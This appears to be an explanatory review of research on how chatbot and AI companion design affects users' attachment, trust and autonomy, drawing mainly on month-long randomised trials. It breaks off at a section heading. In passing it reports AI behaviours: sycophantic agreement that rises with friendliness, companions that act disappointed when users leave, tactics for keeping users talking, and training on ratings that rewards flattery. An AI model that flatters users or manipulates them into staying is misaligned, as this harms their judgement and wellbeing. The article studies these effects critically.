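# How the design of conversational agents affects emotional development, trust and autonomy

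## What can designers change in how a conversational agent talks?

A conversational agent is software that people talk to in ordinary language, by text or voice. Examples include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Nearly all of them now run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation. The same model can give the same advice briskly or tenderly, with or without claiming to have feelings. The company behind the product largely decides which version a user gets, and researchers have begun to measure how that decision affects people's emotional lives, their trust, and their ability to judge and choose for themselves.

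People responded emotionally to far cruder programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, which held typed conversations by matching patterns. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words. The program looked for a keyword in the sentence, swapped the pronouns and returned what was left as a question or a prompt to go on. It had no representation of sadness. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

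In the 1990s Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues tested this sort of anecdote in experiments. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises the results: people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to machines with gendered cues, and favoured a computer on their own team. They did so even while denying that a computer deserves such treatment, which suggests they acted more from habit than belief. Researchers call the finding "computers are social actors". It makes later work harder to interpret, because some friendliness towards a chatbot is just manners. The early experiments also typically involved a single session with a program that followed fixed rules and remembered nothing, so we can't infer from them how months with a modern agent would affect people.

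### The choices

Following a 2019 review by Feine and colleagues, *I wanted it to feel more personal* groups designers' many options into verbal cues (what the agent says and how), visual cues, auditory cues such as voice quality, and "invisible" cues such as response time. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) reproduces the more detailed list, which includes small talk, formality and voice tempo. Seven choices matter most for attachment, trust and judgement.

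| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Text or voice | A sentence appears on the screen, or a lively voice speaks it. |
| Warmth | "Happy to help, and good luck tomorrow!" instead of "Here is the answer." |
| First-person, human-like wording | "I've been thinking about you" instead of "This program can help with that." |
| Response to emotion | "That sounds painful" before any advice, or the advice alone. |
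| Agreement | "You were right to shout at him" instead of "He may have had a reason." |
| Memory | "How did the chemistry test go?", a week after the user mentioned it. |
| Ending | "Goodbye" instead of "Leaving already? I'll miss you." |

Several of these features, including human-likeness, combine smaller design choices. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment that split human-likeness into a picture (a computer or a human photo), a name ("bot#156" or "David") and a manner of communicating, and tested every combination. The manner of communicating itself combined a friendly tone and small talk with details such as the dots that appear while the machine is "thinking". Companion apps can go much further. The checklist in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of such apps, covers whether the companion appears to get hungry or tired, and whether it has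 a personal history that supposedly took place in the physical world. It seems a mistake to treat a human name and an invented childhood as differing only in degree, because most adults can see that the name is a convention, while the childhood is a false statement.

A similar distinction applies to agreement. Validation means telling a person that a feeling is understandable, while sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the person when the facts or fair judgement do not support it. "Anyone would be angry" is validation; "you were right to shout at him" may well be sycophancy. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a test of how models handle companionship, groups sycophantic agreement with human-like self-description, replies that present the chatbot as better than human company, and tactics for keeping the user talking. This grouping is useful for spotting companion-like behaviour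 but too coarse for finding causes, since any one of the four might be responsible for an effect.

Designers can change what an agent remembers and how it responds when a user leaves, and both choices carry social meaning. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, warns that remembering personal details can deepen a bond. It recommends that users control what the agent keeps and that agents show no jealousy or distress when a user leaves. Some companions do act disappointed at a goodbye, according to earlier work cited in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026).

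If a user types "My friends ignored me today," a plain reply could be: "There are many possible reasons. You could ask one of them tomorrow what was going on." A relational reply speaks in the first person, expresses feeling and promises support: "Oh no, I hate that this happened to you! I'm always here for you. Maybe ask one of them tomorrow what was going on?" A transparent reply is also supportive but states that the agent is not human and has no feelings: "It makes sense that this hurt. I'm an AI, so I don't have feelings, but I can help you think it through. You could ask one of them tomorrow what was going on." All three give the same advice, so a difference in how users react would come from how the agent talks. A reply such as "They were never real friends, forget them" would change the content as well.

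It is hard to change a chatbot's style without also changing what it says. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, gave adolescents and their parents two transcripts about a student whose group ignored their ideas, one relational (175 words) and one transparent (179 words). The content matches closely but not perfectly. Only the transparent chatbot suggests, charitably, that groups sometimes overlook good ideas unintentionally. The student's opening line is also stronger in the relational version, which calls the day "awful" rather than saying it "wasn't good". Most experiments on style have small differences like these, which is a reason to want several experiments with different wordings before believing any one result.

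### Where a company sets the manner

The quickest way to change how an agent talks is to give it written instructions. Developers put these in the system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that the model processes along with the user's messages. They might use it to describe a cheerful companion with a name and a hobby, or to tell the model to keep answers short and never claim feelings. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's general document on how its models should behave, models follow a "chain of command" made up of the document itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A firm that builds a companion on an OpenAI model can therefore choose its personality within OpenAI's limits, and the user can adjust it further.

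Designers can easily set an agent's style with written instructions, but users can easily undo them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked the model to change its style partway through a chat, for instance to "act more like a tool". The style shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale when it had been set by a prompt. For their trial, the researchers instead added a fixed numerical pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. With this method, the style barely changed.

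Companies can make an agent's style more durable by training the model further. Staff, contractors or another model write example replies in the desired style, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar replies more likely. The agent then uses that style by default, even without an instruction to do so.

Training on ratings works less directly. People compare two replies to the same message, or users click a thumbs-up. A separate model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the main model to produce replies with high predicted scores. If raters tend to prefer affectionate or agreeable replies, the agent will learn to produce them, even if no designer decided that it should. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios, in *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025), that warmth and sycophancy come from different behaviours, which the company can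 train and test independently. That may be right, but separating them probably takes deliberate effort, because sycophancy rose along with relationship-seeking (attempts to build a social bond) in the model that Kirk and colleagues steered.

Designers make the remaining changes in the interface, outside the model. They choose the agent's name, face and voice, though many companion apps let users choose these themselves. Memory is often stored outside the model too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a second model summarised each conversation, and the software added the summaries to the next day's system prompt.

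Raters judge a single reply as soon as they read it, so a model trained on their scores learns only about the reply's early effects. The benefits of flattery or a declaration of care appear within seconds, while the harms, such as a poor decision or a call to a friend that never happens, appear days later. Kirk and colleagues found some direct evidence of this timing problem. Relationship-seeking versions of their model started with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, but by the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points. A company could address this by collecting ratings after a month or instructing raters to mark flattery down.

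### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Emotional development means learning to recognise, express and manage feelings and to respond to other people's, chiefly in childhood and adolescence. It takes years, but the experiments last minutes or weeks, so researchers measure things that plausibly affect it, such as loneliness, anxiety, contact with other people, and attachment to the agent. Kirk and colleagues, for example, asked participants each week whether they felt sad that their conversations were over.

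Emotional dependence is narrower than attachment and means that a person needs the agent to feel all right. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, measured something close to this by asking how hard it would be to give up AI for a month. Of the children who use AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. These figures overstate emotional dependence by an unknown amount, because the question covers homework help as much as comfort.

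Trust in a conversational agent includes at least two beliefs. Trust in competence is the belief that the agent gets things right. Trust in integrity is the belief that it is honest and does not work against the user's interests, which in practice is partly a belief about the company. A person can find a companion sincere and still ignore its tax advice, or rely on an assistant's facts while suspecting that it favours certain products. Fabes and colleagues describe a related division from research on automation, where trust depends on a system's performance (what it does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why someone designed it). Performance is close to competence, and purpose is closest to integrity. A questionnaire that only asks "How much do you trust this chatbot?" does not separate trust in competence from trust in integrity.

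A rating also can't show whether the trust is deserved. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability, so researchers have to know when the agent is wrong. They usually mix correct and incorrect answers and count how often people follow each. Someone who follows incorrect answers is relying on the agent too much, while rejecting correct ones means relying on it too little. A design that raises trust in every answer will lead people to reject fewer correct answers but follow more incorrect ones.

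Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own judgements, act on them, and stop using the agent when they wish. Questionnaires measure it poorly, because someone whose opinion a chatbot has shifted may still feel free. Researchers can learn more from behaviour, such as whether people's decisions change after a conversation, whether they catch an error, and how long they stay after trying to leave.

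### What a trial can show and a survey cannot

Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. According to the survey's report, lonely children may seek out AI, or heavy use may displace healthier ways of coping. The Jed Foundation, a US mental-health charity, similarly found that students who used AI when in distress reported worse mental health. Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that it is impossible to tell from the data which came first.

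In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which design. With enough participants, each group has similar proportions of lonely and sociable people, and of sceptics and enthusiasts. If the groups differ afterwards by more than luck would explain, the design caused the difference. However, a trial that compares a warm agent with a cold one tests the effect of warmth, not whether either agent is better than none. Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the agent's manner, topic and memory for about 2,000 UK adults who talked to it for a month. They also compared these people with others who had talked to an agent only once, but they had not assigned people to these two groups at random, so they do not interpret that comparison as cause and effect.

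Even in a trial, what people report about their attachment needs checking against what they do. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find or be embarrassed to admit missing a chatbot, and it takes no effort to agree that one feels "sad". Kirk and colleagues therefore also measured a choice. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. The 44% who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (65.6 on a 100-point scale, against 35.9 among those who left), so the two measures support each other. Still, a goodbye might be politeness, which the old experiments with computers would lead us to expect. But the odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations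 as after a single conversation, which politeness alone would not obviously explain.

### How many people seek emotional support from AI

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their earlier use of AI, and 33% said they had turned to it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants, and only 5% had used a product made for companionship. The design of ordinary chatbots therefore matters at least as much here as the design of companion apps.

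Figures for US adults are lower. In February 2026, 10% said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts emotional use at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. Some of the gap between the countries probably comes from differences in the questions, since "social interaction" includes a lot of casual chat. The UK participants also came from an online research panel, whose members may well use AI more than other people in the UK do.

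Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reports that 12% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, based on a survey in autumn 2025. Common Sense Media's figure from March 2026 is much higher, with 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or roughly a third of all children that age, having discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. Discussing a problem is a broader category than getting support, which may explain much of the difference. The Jed Foundation's survey found the highest share, with nearly two-thirds of students using chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. However, its 5,500 students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the foundation, so Pew's 12% is the safer estimate for American teenagers as a whole, at least as of late 2025.

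## Does a friendship-seeking manner make people attached?

A friendship-seeking manner does make people somewhat attached, at least among adults. The best evidence comes from the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, which gave people friendlier or colder versions of the same model. Those with the friendlier versions felt sadder when the conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but their mental health was no better or worse. Researchers disagree about whether either "attachment" or "addiction" is the right word for such a bond.

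### Turning friendliness up and down

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers. The steering vector mentioned earlier is a list of the same length that software adds to those numbers at one chosen layer. If h is the layer's usual numbers and v is the steering vector, the rest of the model receives h + λv instead of h, where the researchers choose the multiplier λ. In this trial, λ ranged from −1 to +1. Positive values made the model more relationship-seeking, negative values made it more distant, and at 0 it behaved as usual.

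To find the right v, the researchers had three language models write pairs of replies to the same messages. One reply in each pair sought a relationship, for example by joking, expressing an emotion, claiming a life experience or taking a personal interest in the user. The other stayed formal and impersonal. The researchers then trained v, without changing the model itself, until adding v made the friendly replies more likely and the formal ones less likely, and subtracting v did the opposite. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, rather than a commercial system such as ChatGPT.

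The results would be hard to interpret if friendliness also made the model less capable. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the replies steadily friendlier as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. For λ between −1 and +1, scores on most of 12 standard tests stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. But sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. The friendly versions therefore probably agreed with people more, and some of their effects may come from that agreement rather than the friendly tone.

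### A month with a friendlier or colder model

Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 began the conversations. Each was randomly assigned one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people on each. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional and personal topics or debated UK policy, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, rated it after each conversation, and answered questions about attachment every Friday. About 91% reached the final session, and drop-out did not differ between the groups. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and filled in another survey about a month later.

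The main comparison is between the two friendly versions (λ above 0) and the two cold ones (λ below 0). All differences below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| What participants reported | Friendly versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI is likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
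| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | +11.0 |
| AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |

The cold versions were deliberately more distant than Llama usually is, so making an ordinary chatbot friendlier would probably cause smaller changes than these.

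People found the friendly versions more engaging but no more helpful. Their early lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, because ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions more, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a less effusive assistant.

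Scores for feeling sad that the conversations were "finished this week", however, were 6.04 points higher on average with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues treated these scores as a measure of separation distress. The scores rose over the month with every version, but more steeply with the friendlier ones. The sense of connection and understanding declined, again more steeply with the friendlier versions, whereas in a good friendship we'd expect people to feel better understood as the weeks go by.

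For some kinds of attachment, the topic of conversation mattered more than the AI's manner. Reliance was 8.6 points higher among people who discussed emotional matters than among those who debated policy, a difference about three times the effect of friendliness. The wording of the questions explains part of this gap, since one asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about "problems or decisions" between sessions, which suits emotional conversations better than policy debates. But wording can't easily explain why the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

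Giving the AI summaries of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable people found it, and mostly none on attachment. People did notice the memory, since those whose model had summaries gave an average of 84 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, against 33 for the rest. Among versions without memory, people rated the friendly ones about 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so a warm manner can apparently give the impression that an agent knows them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* warns that remembering personal details can deepen teenagers' bonds with an agent. These results, from adults over a month, give that warning little support, but it could still be right for younger people or for relationships that last years.

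### More friendliness is not always more appealing

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting its companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and grew less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at an almost human-looking robot, and suggest that intense emotion or claims of lived experience put users off. Because engagement and attachment peaked at the same setting, a company that adjusted its chatbot's personality to maximise engagement would end up at about the setting that produces the most attachment, even if it didn't intend to make anyone attached.

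Commercial models seem to be becoming more relationship-seeking. The researchers collected replies to 100 test prompts from each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking each reply was on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched their steered Llama at λ = 0.28, which they describe as closest to the dose with the greatest impact, λ = 0.5. But 0.28 is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0, and the uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.39 includes values closer to 0. The comparison also relies on a single automated judge and doesn't cover models released after 2025.

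### Mental health and beliefs about AI

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. The friendly and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) in emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Both intervals lie close to zero, so friendliness probably caused no large average benefit or harm within four weeks. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly version, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank as the sessions went on.

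People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session, to find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm or the political ones had done good. Compared with the one-session group, emotional health was no different among people who discussed emotional topics and 0.09 standard deviations better among those who debated policy. The researchers suggest that a daily conversation about feelings may do no direct harm but may take up time that people could use better.

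This explanation is shaky because it rests on the non-random comparison between the two studies. The published confidence interval for the political benefit, 0.08 to 0.25, is also wrong or belongs to a different estimate. An interval from this kind of regression should be centred on the estimate, which is 0.09, but the midpoint of this one is about 0.165. Adding a minus sign before 0.08 would fix the midpoint, but the interval would then include zero, which contradicts the reported p-value of less than 0.001. The size of the benefit is therefore unclear, although the randomised difference of 0.06 doesn't depend on it.

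The changes in belief are easier to trust because they come from the randomised comparison. A month with a friendly version moved participants towards believing that AI assistants in general are aware of themselves, feel pleased when thanked and get upset when insulted. On average, participants still saw their AI as closer to a tool than a friend, and most did not believe that AI is conscious. A single session had no such effect on these beliefs a month later. The trial's design included no attempt to persuade participants of anything about AI consciousness, so people seem to draw conclusions about what AI is from how one model talks.

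### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure that something gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it or continue with it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can feel a strong pull towards a slot machine that stopped being fun long ago. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern. They measured liking by each person's daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by the weekly rating of sadness, then estimated whether each was rising or falling.

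Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2% of participants and both fell in 18.1%. Liking rose while wanting fell in 13.8%. Wanting rose while liking fell in the remaining 23.0%, a pattern the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation".

The 23% is less alarming than it sounds. In total, wanting rose in 68% of people and liking fell in 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do. The classification also depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rises very slightly counts the same as someone who is distraught.

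Friendliness increases the share of people whose wanting rises while their liking falls. The "number needed to harm" was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more would show this pattern. That is about 43 more people per 1,000, or 4.3 percentage points. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies an increase from roughly 21% of users to roughly 25%.

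Emotional conversations alone also led to one additional attached person for every 23 people. Combining a friendly version with emotional topics led to one for every 11, compared with a cold version and political topics. That is about 91 additional people per 1,000, or a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. Real companion apps combine a friendly manner with personal topics, so this is arguably the more realistic figure. But both the manner and the topic change in this comparison, so it doesn't show how friendliness affects someone who would talk about their feelings anyway.

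Participants could be counted without losing sleep, neglecting a friend or failing to stop, so "harm" is a strong word for what this number measures. The rise in sadness also came mainly from the fourth week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. In the first three weeks, the question about conversations being "finished this week" referred to a break for the weekend, but in the fourth it referred to a permanent end. Being sadder about a permanent end is real evidence of a bond, but weak evidence of a craving that grows week by week.

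### Would the effect appear elsewhere?

The goodbye test supports the questionnaire results less firmly than the previous section might suggest. The moderately friendly version received the most goodbyes, but friendly versions as a group did not receive significantly more than cold ones, because the coldest version also received many. Perhaps some people were curious whether it would become friendlier. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the others.

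Another limitation is that the trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was much smaller than the best systems even when the trial ran, between April and June 2025. Newer models write far better. A better model might make the same degree of friendliness more convincing, which would increase attachment. It might also make intense friendliness less off-putting, in which case the peak at λ = 0.5 would move. The preliminary study showed that the friendliest replies were still coherent, but they could have been clumsy.

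Any month-long trial will lag behind the models that people use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are trying a faster method, in which chatbots talk to other AI systems that play the part of users (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). Developers could run such simulations before releasing a product to find out whether a chatbot becomes more possessive or more flattering as a relationship develops, but the simulations can't show whether a person would miss the chatbot.

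The participants also differ from the people we should worry about most. They were adults paid to talk for a few minutes a day to an AI they had not chosen. Someone who seeks out a companion late at night may react more strongly, and so may adolescents, who tend to prefer a relational style. The trial also had no randomly assigned group that went without AI, and neither did the OpenAI and MIT trial in the next section.

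### Is it really attachment?

In attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, an attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), suffers when separated from them, and gains enough security from them to explore the world (a "secure base"). Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues applied these criteria to 12 studies of robots and chatbots in a review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they found people form meaningful bonds, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

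The trial by Kirk and colleagues would not fully meet these criteria either. It measured distress at separation with one question, and its questions about reliance partly covered the safe haven. It reported no results on whether the AI served as a secure base, for example whether talking to it made people braver about a job interview or a difficult conversation at home.

De Freitas (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* and argues that users of AI companions show all four signs. Regular users of Replika rated their companion as closer to them than anyone they knew except a close family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, and only the loss of a pet ranked higher. After Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users' Reddit posts contained more sadness and more talk of loss than ChatGPT users'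 posts did after the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The four signs are not equally well supported, though. For the desire to stay close, De Freitas relies partly on interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked. Such accounts help explain what a bond feels like. But *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that they can't show how common it is or whether the AI caused any harm that people report. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative. It includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students who did not, and a survey in which 18% of teenagers had used companions to practise social interactions. Neither shows that people explore more because they feel safe with the AI.

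Much of the disagreement may come from studying different users. Impram and colleagues' review covered robots and simple scripted chatbots alongside modern language models, while the strongest evidence on the other side comes from committed users of one companion app. ChatGPT users in the closeness study ranked it below every human relationship. Some Replika users are probably attached in nearly the full sense, while most people who use a general assistant probably are not. The review is also weaker evidence that attachment is absent than it might appear, because Impram and colleagues had lost the records of their original search and don't present the 12 studies as a complete set. The randomised trial is better evidence than either paper for the milder claim that a friendlier manner makes people miss an agent more.

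### Is it addiction?

Addiction is a stronger claim than attachment, because a person can be attached to something without losing control over their use of it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides chatbot addiction into escapist role-play, "pseudosocial" companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes". This division is useful even if "addiction" is the wrong word, because a friendly manner seems much more relevant to companionship than to an endless search for information.

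*People are not becoming “AIholic”*, a paper about ChatGPT addiction, argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and impaired functioning. According to the paper, research on chatbots has not supplied that evidence. Researchers had nonetheless developed at least four questionnaires for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when AI companions change or disappear, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

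The questionnaires make the dispute harder to settle. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some may not distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. A programmer who can't work during an outage and a lonely person who can't sleep without a goodnight message might get similar scores. Other questionnaires measure emotional closeness but not signs of dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* cites a definition of addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. A researcher who uses that definition can't test whether attachment leads to addiction, because the definition already includes attachment.

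Some evidence suggests that attachment can grow without dependence. In a 2024 experiment, 89 adults used an assistant such as ChatGPT or Pi for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, for example to talk through personal struggles, while 60 others carried on as normal. The assigned users reported more attachment, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependence. The experiment tested using an assistant for emotional purposes, not the assistant's manner, and five weeks may be too short for dependence to develop.

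*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the same people a year later. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical tasks, tended to have more problematic use, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. The purpose of use explained more of this link than its frequency did, and the purpose that mattered was managing feelings. This fits the trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which emotional topics had the larger effect on reliance.

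However, part of the link comes from the questionnaire. Suh and colleagues based their measure on a scale that counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so people who use AI to manage their feelings start with a higher score. The researchers also left out the questions most relevant to addiction, about anxiety when AI is unavailable and failed attempts to cut down, because another part of their survey covered similar ground.

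## Does an expressive voice matter, or mainly the amount of use?

The main trial comparing talking and typing chatbots found no reliable difference in their effects on people, even though a voice can carry a laugh, a pause or a softer tone. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but people having a bad month may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Experiments that assign use, rather than leaving it to participants, give better evidence. They suggest that AI can comfort people briefly, but that regular use may slightly reduce their contact with others.

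### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages to ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

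In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who talked to the chatbot appeared less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The revised version reports no significant effect of any assigned condition, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned.

Both versions describe the same trial, so the difference comes from the analysis, probably from how each version treats usage time. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from the same team, reports that voice was associated with better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration", that is, when comparing text and voice users who had spent the same amount of time on the chatbot.

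Comparing only people with equal use can undo the randomisation. Suppose that talking is more fun than typing but has no effect on loneliness. Many cheerful people will then talk for ten minutes a day because they enjoy it, while those who type for ten minutes will more often be lonely people with a stronger reason to persist. If we compare only the ten-minute users, voice will seem to reduce loneliness.

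Comparing the groups as they were randomly assigned avoids this problem, so the revised result is more trustworthy. But the trial could have missed a small effect of voice. If the groups were about equal, each mode had roughly 327 people, which is enough for a simple comparison to reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but not a smaller one. The trial also tested OpenAI's voices from early 2025 or before, and a more lifelike voice might have a larger effect.

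### Why did heavy users do worse?

Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the March version, that the researchers did not assign how much each participant used the chatbot. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Ophir and colleagues think it is more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that such short conversations made people lonely.

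In their example, a man starts with the highest possible loneliness score, 32, and improves to 22. He would probably still be lonelier than most participants at the end. If he also used the chatbot a lot, heavy use might look harmful even though his loneliness had fallen.

This example is weaker than it looks, because Fang and colleagues took starting scores into account. In simplified form, their analysis was:

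loneliness at week 4 = a + b × loneliness at the start + c × daily use

Here c compares people who started out equally lonely, so the man's high starting score would mostly not count against the chatbot. Ophir and colleagues recommend analysing the change in loneliness instead, but the estimate of c is the same if the starting score stays in the equation, because subtracting it from both sides only changes b to b − 1.

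Their broader objection is still right, because a starting score can't account for what happens later. If someone's partner leaves in the second week, that person may talk to the chatbot more and be lonelier by the fourth week. The analysis would then attribute some of the effect of the break-up to the chatbot.

Ophir and colleagues prefer to emphasise that participants were less lonely, on average, at the end of the month. This is poor evidence that chatbots helped, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and people who sign up during a lonely spell may feel better a month later whatever they do.

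### Voice in ordinary use

Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside the trial. To protect users' privacy, they used a language model to detect emotional cues in conversations, such as a user expressing loneliness or the assistant using a pet name. In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

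Users choose when to talk and when to type, so this doesn't mean that voice makes people emotional. They may prefer to talk when they want to complain about a bad day, for example, and will probably type when they need help with a broken spreadsheet. A comparison of ChatGPT's two voice modes also provides little evidence that expressiveness is the cause. Standard Voice Mode wrote a reply and read it aloud, while the newer Advanced Voice Mode worked directly with sound. Emotional cues were slightly more common in the standard mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have been used to the advanced mode.

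The main analysis covered more than 3 million conversations. It compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations generally contained more emotional cues, but the two groups gave similar answers in a survey completed by 4,076 of their members. Only a minority of either group saw ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. They were also slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. The survey may have missed some of the most devoted voice users because it appeared on ChatGPT's website, whereas Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

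A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. A trial whose participants averaged five minutes a day therefore provides little evidence about the people we might worry about most, who may talk to ChatGPT for hours.

Results from an older kind of voice agent hint that having a screen might also matter. Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and her colleagues gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people over 50 who lived alone, and asked them to use them for at least 30 minutes a day. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, according to *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026). The systematic review *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* gives an average fall from 1.85 to 1.65 on a loneliness questionnaire. The median fall was 0.45 among people whose device had a screen and 0.15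 among those with an audio-only device.

The screen also let people make video calls, so the whole difference can't be credited to a richer kind of agent. For one participant, at least, the device helped by letting him call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time.

### Relief after a conversation
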